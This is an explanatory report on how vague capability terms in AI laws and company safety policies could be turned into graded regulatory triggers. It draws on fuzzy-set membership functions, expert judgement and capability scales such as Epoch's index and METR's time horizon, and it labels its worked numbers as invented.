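# Graded regulatory thresholds for AI capability: turning vague terms into triggers with expert judgement and fuzzy sets

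## Vague capability terms in AI rules and the idea of a graded threshold

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often make a developer's duties depend on how capable its model is. For example, a clause might require new safety tests, or a notice to a regulator, before a company releases a model that is "substantially more capable" than earlier ones. Two careful readers can apply such a clause to the same model and disagree. A graded threshold is one way to make such terms usable. Experts judge how well the term fits different cases. A curve fitted to their judgements then gives each level of capability a degree between 0 and 1, which represents how fully the term applies. Each duty starts at a degree the rule-maker has chosen in advance.

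"Substantially more capable" doesn't specify the reference model, meaning the AI model that the new one is compared with. It could be the developer's last release, the last model that went through full testing, or the best model on the market. This choice alone can decide whether a new model counts as substantially more capable, since a small company's model might be far ahead of the company's last release and far behind the market leader.

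The phrase also leaves the scale undefined. A model can improve at mathematics without improving at biology. One candidate is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, though building a good index is a problem in itself. A rule-maker who has chosen a reference model and an index must still decide how large a gain is substantial, where the gain is the new model's index minus the reference model's.

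No AI law or company safety policy is known to contain the exact words "substantially more capable", so this report uses the phrase as an example of vague capability terms. Similar phrases do appear in actual rules, and rule-makers have either kept the vague wording, replaced it with a number, or left the decision to an official.

### Keeping the words

The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses several such terms in its definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can also handle a "wide range" of different tasks by "competently performing" them. The definition gives no measure for "significant", "competently" or "wide". The Act places its heaviest duties for model developers on those whose models have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that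 "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

The second definition does supply a reference point, but it rises with every new leading model. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a new model must match them in every capability or in at least one. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), describes the standard as deliberately broad because the Commission expects it to evolve.

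California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model of this class or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not quantify "substantially". The EU AI Act avoids this problem in its definition of "substantial modification", which applies to AI systems (finished products, as opposed to the models inside them). Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. This definition does not require anyone to measure the size of the change. It works because the Act has a list of requirements to check against, which a clause about capability in general lacks.

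### Putting a number in their place

The usual substitute is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that compute is appealing because capability tends to rise with it, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it fairly easily.

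The AI Act combines its vague terms with a compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows that it falls short of the most advanced models, and the Commission may change the figure. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives all set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California also limits its strictest rules to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

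The European Commission chose a much lower number for "competently performing". Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rest on the view that a precise list of the relevant capabilities and tasks is not feasible, and that the many companies affected need something simple to check. A model therefore meets the test if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data.

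Under the same guidelines, however, a model above the numerical threshold is not a general-purpose model if it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model below the threshold is one if it can. The Commission gives the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations, which exceeds the threshold but is out of scope if it can only transcribe. Developers can therefore use the threshold to predict how ordinary cases will be classified, but unusual cases still depend on how the vague term is interpreted. The guidelines also do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

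According to a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation because several of its example models did not represent those the Act should cover. Academic and non-profit groups had trained these models for research only. Any method that derives a threshold from example cases will also be sensitive to which cases are chosen.

The European Commission had to decide how much modification makes an AI model count as a new one. The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* turns this into a compute threshold, under which a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 9 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 3 × 10^24. The law firm Slaughter and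 May, in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, calls the criterion indicative and adds that fixed thresholds apply where a modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure. The Commission describes the bar as high and expects most fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) to fall below it. Because the test measures compute rather than its effect, a modification could greatly alter a model's abilities and stay under the threshold, or achieve nothing and cross it.

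Compute thresholds in general share that weakness. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that stacked proxies drift away from their purpose. Better training methods let developers build strong models below the threshold, while growing budgets push ordinary models above it. When the Biden administration introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center is a think tank arguing for a different definition, and its claim that the existing ones have no strong technical basis is contestable. But the Institute for Law & AI's paper, which is more favourable to compute thresholds, also accepts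 the point about better training methods.

In May 2024, California's Senate passed a version of SB 1047, later vetoed by the governor, that would have written a comparison of capability into law. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model whose compute could reasonably be expected to give it "similar or greater performance" than a model trained above that line in 2024, as judged by commonly used benchmarks. The comparison therefore had a fixed reference year and a type of scale, though the bill described the scale loosely. After protests that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators amended it repeatedly, and the final version replaced the performance test with a cost floor of $100 million. The bill then no longer reached strong models built with little compute, and it exempted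 models built with a lot of compute if they fell below the cost floor.

Companies write rules of this kind for themselves as well. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve developers with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The most exact treatment of a vague comparison appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under that policy the company ran a full assessment of dangerous capabilities whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

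- a fourfold increase in what the company calls Effective Compute, on automated tests in areas relevant to risk;
- six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and other ways of drawing more out of a model.

Effective Compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra compute that would have produced it. If a new model does as well on the tests as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, the increase is fourfold, whether it came from more hardware or better methods. This addresses the main complaint against plain compute thresholds. The second condition was cruder, as Anthropic admitted. It counted calendar months because Anthropic had no measure for the kind of improvement it covered. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the officer in charge of the policy decided otherwise.

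Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer includes these numbers. It requires a separate risk analysis when the company publicly deploys a model that Anthropic itself determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no scale for measuring the difference and no amount that would count as significant. Anthropic's policy page describes an earlier commitment to write reports on sabotage risk for future leading models "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", which also names a reference model but gives no scale or amount. The 2025 policy warned that Effective Compute was a fairly new concept and might be replaced by another metric, but Version 3.4 contains no replacement for this purpose. Version 3.4 does attempt a numerical threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but Anthropic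 acknowledges in the changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The wordings fill in the three blanks to very different extents:

| Wording | Reference model | Scale | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High-impact capabilities", EU AI Act | The most advanced general-purpose models | None fixed | "Match or exceed" |
| Performance test in SB 1047, May 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations in 2024 | Benchmarks in common use | "Similar or greater" |
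| Modified model, European Commission | The original model | Training compute of the modification | More than one-third of the original's |
| "Notably more capable", Anthropic, 2025 | Last model to go through full assessment | Effective Compute, or calendar time | Fourfold, or six months |
| "Significantly more capable", Anthropic, 2026 | All models with published risk analyses | None | None |

The last column contains figures only where the scale is compute, calendar time, or performance converted into compute. None of these rules sets a number for a gain in benchmark results themselves, though regulators have shown some interest in doing so. The European Commission left open the possibility of using benchmarks to decide what counts as a general-purpose model, and its research service published an outside study by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact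 Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*.

### Leaving the decision to an official

The United States government took another route in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which concerns models with advanced abilities in cyber attack and defence. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order sets no numerical threshold and does not describe the capability a model must have to be covered.

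Designation has modest consequences. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, and can give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly says that this section does not authorize compulsory licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that an intelligence agency makes the designation decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

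An official with good tests can weigh evidence that no statute could list, and can adjust the threshold as the technology changes. But because the benchmarking is classified and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", a company cannot work out from the published text where its next model will fall and has to ask.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and uncertainty

A capability term can be hard to apply for different reasons, which need different remedies. A term is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings. For example, "more capable" may mean better at the tasks the reference model already performs, or able to perform more kinds of task. A drafter can fix this by stating which meaning applies.

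Uncertainty about facts comes from missing information. Suppose the law sets a threshold of 10^25 operations and nobody outside the company knows how much compute went into a model. The rule is clear, and better records would settle the case. Similarly, if a benchmark score has a wide margin of error, more testing would narrow the margin.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases that would remain even after exact measurement and agreement on the sense of the words. Suppose everyone agrees on what "more capable" means, accepts the same index for it, and knows exactly how large a gain is on that index. There may still be no answer to whether the gain is substantial. Very small gains clearly are not and very large ones clearly are, but the meaning of the word does not fix a point between them where "substantial" begins. Philosophers disagree about what a borderline case is, but they generally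 agree that such cases exist.

"Competently" is vague in the same way. One of the European Commission's examples is a sound-effects model that can produce speech, but too poorly to stay consistent through a brief conversation. That model is out of scope, and few people would object. But a long series of models could lead from it to one that converses as well as an educated adult, with each model very slightly more coherent than the one before. The final model is competent at conversation, yet no single step is large enough to have made the difference.

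Statutory language tends to mix ambiguity, uncertainty and vagueness. The term "high-impact capabilities" is ambiguous about whether a model must match the leading models in every area, and vague about how far down the ranking "the most advanced" extends. It is also uncertain what a newly trained model can do. A compute threshold removes the vagueness from the text of the rule but leaves a gap between what the rule measures and what legislators cared about.

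### Fuzzy sets and the graded threshold

In 1965 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh published a paper called "Fuzzy Sets", which gave vague classes a mathematical form. An ordinary set divides everything into members and non-members. One can write it as a function that gives each object either 1 (in) or 0 (out). Zadeh allowed the function to take any value from 0 to 1, so that an object can belong to a set to a degree. The function is called a membership function:

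μ(x) = the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the term applies to x

One of Zadeh's examples was the class of numbers "much greater than 1", which is similar to "substantially more". He suggested a degree of 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a description precise, albeit subjective. The subjectivity is a serious problem for a regulator, because Zadeh made up the values and a rule that binds companies needs a better basis for them. Expert judgements are meant to provide that basis.

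Here is a small example for "substantially more capable", in which every number is invented. Suppose the reference model scores 140 on a capability index. Experts agree that a gain of 4 points or less is clearly not substantial and that a gain of 12 points or more clearly is. These two values are anchors: points on the scale that experts tie to a fixed degree, here 0 and 1. Joining them with a straight line gives, for a gain g:

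- μ(g) = 0 if g is 4 or less
- μ(g) = (g − 4) / 8 if g lies between 4 and 12
- μ(g) = 1 if g is 12 or more

A new model that scores 149 has a gain of 9, so the degree to which its gain counts as substantial is (9 − 4) / 8 = 0.625. This is not a 62.5 per cent chance that the gain is substantial, because the gain is known exactly. The degree reaches 0.5 at a gain of 8, the crossover point, where the term applies exactly as much as it fails to apply.

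To get from degrees to duties, the rule-maker chooses cut levels. A cut level is the degree at or above which a duty applies, and the trigger is the gain at which the curve reaches it. With this curve, the trigger for a cut level c is 4 + 8c:

| Duty (invented) | Cut level | Trigger (gain in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | 0.25 | 6 |
| Submit test results | 0.5 | 8 |
| Pass an outside audit before release | 0.75 | 10 |

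The model with a gain of 9 owes the notice and the test results, and escapes the audit.

A sharp line, by contrast, imposes all the duties on one side and none on the other. In fuzzy-set terms, it is a membership function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single value. Under Anthropic's fourfold rule, for example, an increase of 3.9 did not count at all, while an increase of 4 counted in full. Suppose two models have gains of 7.9 and 8.1, a difference that might only be noise in the tests. With a sharp line at 8, all three duties apply to the second model and none to the first. With the graded version, the notice duty applies to both models and the audit duty to neither, so only the test-results duty differs.

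Each trigger in a graded threshold is still an exact point on the scale, so a developer just short of one still has a reason to stay there. Less depends on any single trigger, though, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether that is worth the added complexity.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a membership function for an AI capability term such as "substantially more capable", "high-impact capabilities" or "competently performing". The parts exist separately. Rule-makers have the vague terms, AI researchers have indices that place models on a single scale, and fuzzy-set researchers have spent decades asking people for degrees of membership in classes such as "tall" or "warm". An agency that wanted its own curve would have to start by setting the anchors, because the 4 and 12 used above are not based on expert judgement or data.

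## The scale on which "more capable" is measured

A membership function assigns a degree of membership to each value on a scale, so an agency needs to choose the scale before it can ask experts for those degrees. The choice is easy for a word like "tall", because height has an accepted unit, such as the centimetre. Capability has no such unit, so the agency has to pick one of several constructed measures, and its choice affects which models the rule covers.

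The scale must at least put models in the right order, but order alone doesn't measure the size of a gain. If experts decide that a gain of 4 points is not substantial, that judgement applies to other pairs of models only if 4 points means roughly the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Exam marks usually lack this property, unlike degrees Celsius. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of three people who score 3, 4 and 6 out of 10 on a maths test. The order probably reflects their ability, but the scores don't establish that the second gap in ability is twice the first.

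The scale also needs room above the current best scores. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, at which point the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Most laws are meant to last longer than that. Finally, the regulator has to know the measurement error, since otherwise a gain of 3 points might just be noise.

### One score from four benchmarks

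Hobbhahn and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, sets out a complete method for building such a scale, designed to identify models with "high-impact capabilities". Its worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (the hardest level of a mathematics test) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

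The first step is to standardise the results. For each benchmark, the authors subtract the average score and divide by a measure of the spread, so that a test with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate the others. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the four tests along which the models differ most. This combination is the first principal component, and the authors interpret it as general capability. Because the averages and spreads stay fixed, the calculation for a new model reduces to one line, with each benchmark score running from 0 to 1:

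Score = 2.60 M + 3.27 G + 2.30 L + 1.98 H − 5.25

Here M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G the result on GPQA-diamond, L the result on MATH-level-5 and H the result on HumanEval.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests. The formula gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The authors set the threshold at that value, so a model has high-impact capabilities if it does at least as well as GPT-4o. They chose GPT-4o only as an illustration and would leave the real choice to the enforcing authority. Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold. Mistral Large, at 0.94, would have reached it with two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

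After standardisation, each test contributes about a quarter of the weight, and the authors expect that a plain average would give much the same result as the more elaborate method. They offer a simpler version along those lines. The first component accounts for 69 per cent of the variation between models, so a single number leaves out nearly a third of it.

To keep costs down, the authors suggest testing in tiers, with illustrative cut-off scores. A developer would first run MMLU-Pro, and a model that scored below 65 per cent would need no further tests. The next tier has minimum scores of 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass both tiers would take the remaining tests. In the full proposal, these include expensive tests in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps.

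In the annexes, the authors test how stable the ranking is using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to the scores gave a tau of 0.91, which means about 23 of the 528 possible pairs among the 33 models changed places. Dropping any one benchmark gave values from 0.91 to 0.93, and dropping two gave 0.80 to 0.88. Even when the authors fitted the weights to only three randomly chosen models, tau averaged 0.81.

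The authors conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. However, all of these checks concern the order of the models, and none tests whether the distances between them hold steady. A membership function for "substantially more capable" would depend on those distances.

The example data also has faults, as the authors acknowledge. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens (the units of text a model produces) before it gave an answer. On Epoch AI's index, described below, the same model scores almost 11 points higher than GPT-4o. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73 per cent on the hardest mathematics problems in the table, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o, which is almost certainly another error. A regulator would need to standardise how each test is run before it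 could rely on any formula.

The scale's limited room at the top is a bigger problem. A model with perfect marks on all four tests would score 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025. It scored 95 per cent on MATH-level-5 and 97 per cent on HumanEval, so those two tests could hardly distinguish it from a better model. The authors thought that HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro was close.

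One of the two agent benchmarks proposed for the full version, SWE-bench Verified, has since lost much of its credibility. It tests models on software engineering problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), an OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of these problems in training. At least 59 per cent of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

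Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipated this kind of decay. They propose replacing a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of its ceiling, and updating the tests, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. That keeps the list of covered models current, but a new set of benchmarks produces new weights and therefore a new scale. A one-point gain would no longer represent the same improvement after an update, and any curve that experts had drawn on the old scale would need to be converted or redrawn.

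### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index gets around saturation by linking many tests together. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a scale built from 41 benchmarks, whose relative difficulty Epoch works out from models that took several of them. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test. The technique, called item response theory, comes from education, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

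expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the benchmark results, then rescales capability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130.

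The same gain on the index can raise scores more on one benchmark than on another. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. As a model moves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML. Experts who have no intuition for what 10 points means could look at conversions like these before judging whether a gain is substantial.

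The index does less well on meaningful differences. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, acknowledges that one number cannot cleanly capture capability and defends using one mainly for simplicity. Researchers also disagree on how many numbers would be needed. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three underlying factors, and attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which models the researchers tested.

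The Effective Altruism Forum essay goes further and argues that the distances between models come from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which Epoch assumes has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data only fixes the order of the models. The essay concedes that a different curve would leave the broad picture intact and mostly change small gaps, such as the one between two successive releases. This is a minor issue for someone studying ten years of progress, but a bigger one for a regulator, who has to decide whether a gain of a few points between two releases sets off a trigger.

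Epoch AI publishes a 90 per cent interval for each model, which covers the measurement error that its statistical model accounts for. The two models that fix the scale have no error by construction, and intervals tend to be wider for models far from them. The models that a regulator cares about most are among the less precisely measured. In the data Epoch used for its analysis of the frontier (the most capable models at a given time), the interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which has the highest score, 162.5.

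The index can score models more capable than today's best only as long as someone keeps writing harder tests. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, so a model that scored above 90 per cent on every benchmark would be left out. Epoch also refits the whole index as results come in, and Globaia, a site that republishes the data, notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points. A rule that uses the index would therefore have to name a dated edition. It would also have to name the publisher, since Anthropic runs its own version with internal benchmarks, and according to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

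Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) appeared. The rate for other models was about 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dated the acceleration to April 2024, with rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The 14-point figure uses data from 1 September 2026. Two days later, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) places at 167. The trend line predicts 165.3 for that date, with a range of about 162 to 171, so the new score is no reason to revise the rate.

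### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures capability in hours and minutes. METR records how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and GPT-5 at 214. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so these figures are approximate.

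*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong discussion, fairly describes the time horizon as concrete in meaning but limited to a narrow range of coding tasks, and the index as broader but abstract, with no human baseline. An expert can picture a task that takes a programmer four hours much more easily than a gain of 4 index points. But the difference in breadth shouldn't be exaggerated, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that the index is also concentrated in programming and mathematics.

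A more immediate problem is that the time horizon can't currently give reliable measurements for the most capable models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks, and the result for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". If two leading models both exceed 16 hours, nobody can calculate the gain from one to the other. A regulator could still use the scale for weaker models, but those are seldom the models regulators are concerned about.

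### One word, two curves

Epoch's researchers take the logarithm of the time horizon before they compare it with the index, because progress then looks roughly like a straight line on both. Taking a logarithm turns ratios into differences. If the two scales really are related in this way, adding a fixed number of index points corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor. Two steps in the published figures show the pattern:

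| Step | Gain on Epoch's index | Minutes added | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60) | 15.6 points | 56.5 | 17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) to GPT-5 (214) | 8.2 points | 154 | 3.6 |

The first step is almost twice as large as the second in index points, but little more than a third as large in minutes. Which step made a model "substantially more capable" therefore depends on the scale used.

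The effect on a membership function can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts think in hours and say that one extra hour is clearly not a substantial gain and that four extra hours clearly are. The second row of the table implies that each index point lengthens the time horizon by about 17 per cent, a rough rate that is adequate for this example. For a reference model with a one-hour horizon, the anchors are at two and five hours, which correspond to gains of about 4.5 and 10.4 index points. For a reference model with a 16-hour horizon, the anchors are at 17 and 20 hours, which correspond to gains of only about 0.4 and 1.4 points.

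If the curve is defined in hours, the gain in index points needed to count as "more capable" gets much smaller as models improve. If it is defined in index points, the number of extra hours needed keeps growing. Both are mathematically valid. The agency should tell its experts which scale they are judging on and ask them again before converting their answers to another.

### Fixed and moving reference models

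A gain also depends on the reference model. The simplest choice is to use one fixed model, such as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Epoch's index places at 128.8. By mid-August 2026 Epoch had scored several dozen models released that year, and the lowest was Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's smaller models, at 142.4, a gain of 13.6 points. Under the invented curve from the opening example, where a gain of 12 or more has degree 1, all of those models would be substantially more capable than the reference model and would trigger all three duties. GPT-5 would be a more demanding reference, but at 14 points a year the frontier gains 12 points on any fixed model in about ten months, and weaker developers' models reach that level later.

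The obvious remedy, comparing each new model with the best one before it, can miss a large rise made up of small gains. Epoch's data lists 12 models that set a new record after o1-mini in September 2024, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Together they raised the frontier by almost 26 points, but their average gain over the previous record was only 2.2 points. Eleven of them gained less than 4, which gives a degree of 0. The other, OpenAI's o1, gained 6.03, which just reaches the trigger for notifying the regulator. None would have had to submit test results. Developers could also stay below the triggers on purpose by releasing improvements in small steps.

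Changing the reference model only when a new model triggers the duty avoids both outcomes. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this by comparing each new model with the last one to go through full assessment. Small gains then add up until they reach the trigger. If the whole industry is treated as one sequence, starting from o1-mini with a trigger of 8 points, the duty would have fallen on o3 in April 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

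In the same exercise, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been just below the threshold in March 2025, with a gain of 7.99, and GPT-5.2 Pro would have been just above it, with 8.01. The difference of 0.02 points is far smaller than the index's intervals, which are several points wide.

### When a modified model counts as new

If a developer alters an existing model, the original is the natural reference, but it is hard to say how much the altered version differs from it. In another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change in behaviour.

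The authors prefer to compare capability profiles. Each version of a model gets a level in each of four cognitive domains, taken from a companion framework for categorising general-purpose models. The distance between two versions is the sum of the four changes, ignoring plus and minus signs. With invented numbers, a model that goes from levels of 4, 4, 4 and 4 to levels of 5, 4, 4 and 3 has moved a distance of 2, although its average is unchanged. A model can thus count as new because it got worse, which no test of "more capable" would detect. The authors also considered using only the largest single change, but they prefer the sum because successive updates in the same direction add up to the same total as one big update.

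The second method compares individual answers. It takes the rate at which the two versions agree on multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement to be expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For instance, observed agreement of 0.8 and expected agreement of 0.5 give a similarity of 0.6. The two methods can give different results, because a modified model may get different questions right yet be equally good overall. The paper favours profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do, and because comparing answers depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

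Full testing is burdensome, so the study also considers proxies such as the cost of the modification, the compute or data it used, and how much the model's parameters changed. The European Commission's one-third rule is such a proxy. Pacchiardi and colleagues say only experiments can establish how well any proxy predicts a change in behaviour, partly because fine-tuning methods differ in efficiency and partly because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. They outline an experiment in which researchers would store several models at progressively lower numerical precision and measure how far each model's profile shifts.

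The study does not set a threshold. According to the study, there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and the number is mostly a policy choice, to be made with data on how many modified models each option would catch. Even with a careful measure of change, "new" is as vague as "substantially", and somebody still has to judge how much change is enough.

### The scale for the examples that follow

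From here on, the worked examples measure gain in points on Epoch's index, because it can still separate models at the frontier and has published error intervals. The four-benchmark score is close to its ceiling, and METR's tasks are too short for the leading models. However, distances on Epoch's index depend on an assumed curve, so experts will need concrete comparisons to understand what a point means. At 14 points a year, the invented anchors of 4 and 12 points represent about three and a half and ten months of progress at the frontier.

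## What a degree of membership means

Suppose a new model gains 9 points on Epoch's index, and a curve gives that gain a degree of membership of 0.7. A developer whose duties depend on that figure will want to know what it means. The experts need to know even earlier, before they can sensibly supply a number. In *The Likelihood Interpretation as the Foundation of Fuzzy Set Theory*, Cattaneo complains that most applied work on fuzzy sets doesn't explain what the degrees mean. He argues that without an interpretation, the degrees are arbitrary and nothing justifies the rules for combining them.

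A slightly wider curve than the one in the opening example makes the arithmetic easier. Let it rise in a straight line from 0 at a gain of 2 points to 1 at a gain of 12, with both anchors invented:

μ(g) = (g − 2) / 10 for gains between 2 and 12

A gain of 9 then has degree 0.7, and the crossover point is 7.

### Five readings of 0.7

Bilgiç and Türkşen, in *Measurement of Membership Functions*, review the meanings that researchers have given to such numbers, and stress that each meaning calls for its own way of questioning people. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay (1999), in *Methods for the Construction of Membership Functions*, list the five best-known interpretations. For a gain of 9 points they come to this:

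| Reading | What 0.7 means | Question for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 70 experts in 100 would call the gain substantial | Is this gain substantial, yes or no? |
| Share of sharp lines | 70 per cent of the acceptable places for a sharp line lie at or below 9 points | What are the lowest and highest points at which one could reasonably draw the line? |
| Similarity | The gain resembles a clear case to degree 0.7 | How closely does this gain resemble that one, which everybody calls substantial? |
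| Strength of judgement | The gain stands at 0.7 on a scale of how substantial gains seem | How substantial is this gain, from 0 to 10? |
| Payoff | Calling the gain substantial carries a risk of 0.3 | You pay €100 if an adjudicator rejects your claim that the gain is substantial. What fee would you want for making it? |

Cattaneo uses height to illustrate the degree of membership as a share of raters. Randomly chosen people learn that John is 180 cm tall and pick a label for him. The share who pick "tall" is the degree to which 180 cm counts as tall. This share depends on who is in the population, which labels are on the list and how the question is worded. For example, experts will probably choose "substantial" less often if "moderate" is also on the list.

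Cattaneo interprets a degree of membership as a likelihood. This differs from the plain share because only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so a curve that peaks at 0.8 means the same as that curve stretched to peak at 1. Stretching is harmless for a statistician who hears that John is tall and wants to estimate his height. But a regulator starts with a known gain and must decide whether the word applies. Stretching the curve would raise a degree of 0.7 to 0.875, enough to trigger a duty with a cut level of 0.75. The regulator should therefore keep the plain share.

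Goodman showed that any randomly drawn set defines a fuzzy set, in which a case's degree of membership is the chance that the random set contains it. This is the formal counterpart of the share of sharp lines. In an invented panel of 100 raters, each rater has a personal line and calls a gain substantial if it is at or above that line. The lowest line is at 2.1 points, the next at 2.2, and so on up to 12.0. Seventy of these lines are at or below 9, so 70 raters call a gain of 9 points substantial, and the share of raters equals the share of lines.

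The two shares differ when raters hesitate. If all 100 raters thought a gain of 9 was borderline but leaned towards yes, a poll would give it a degree of 1, although nobody thought the case was clear. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay point out that polling assumes vagueness comes from disagreement between people. A regulator can also capture hesitation by asking each rater for a range of acceptable lines. If all lines in the range count equally, a rater who would accept any line from 6 to 10 points contributes 0.75 to the degree of a gain of 9.

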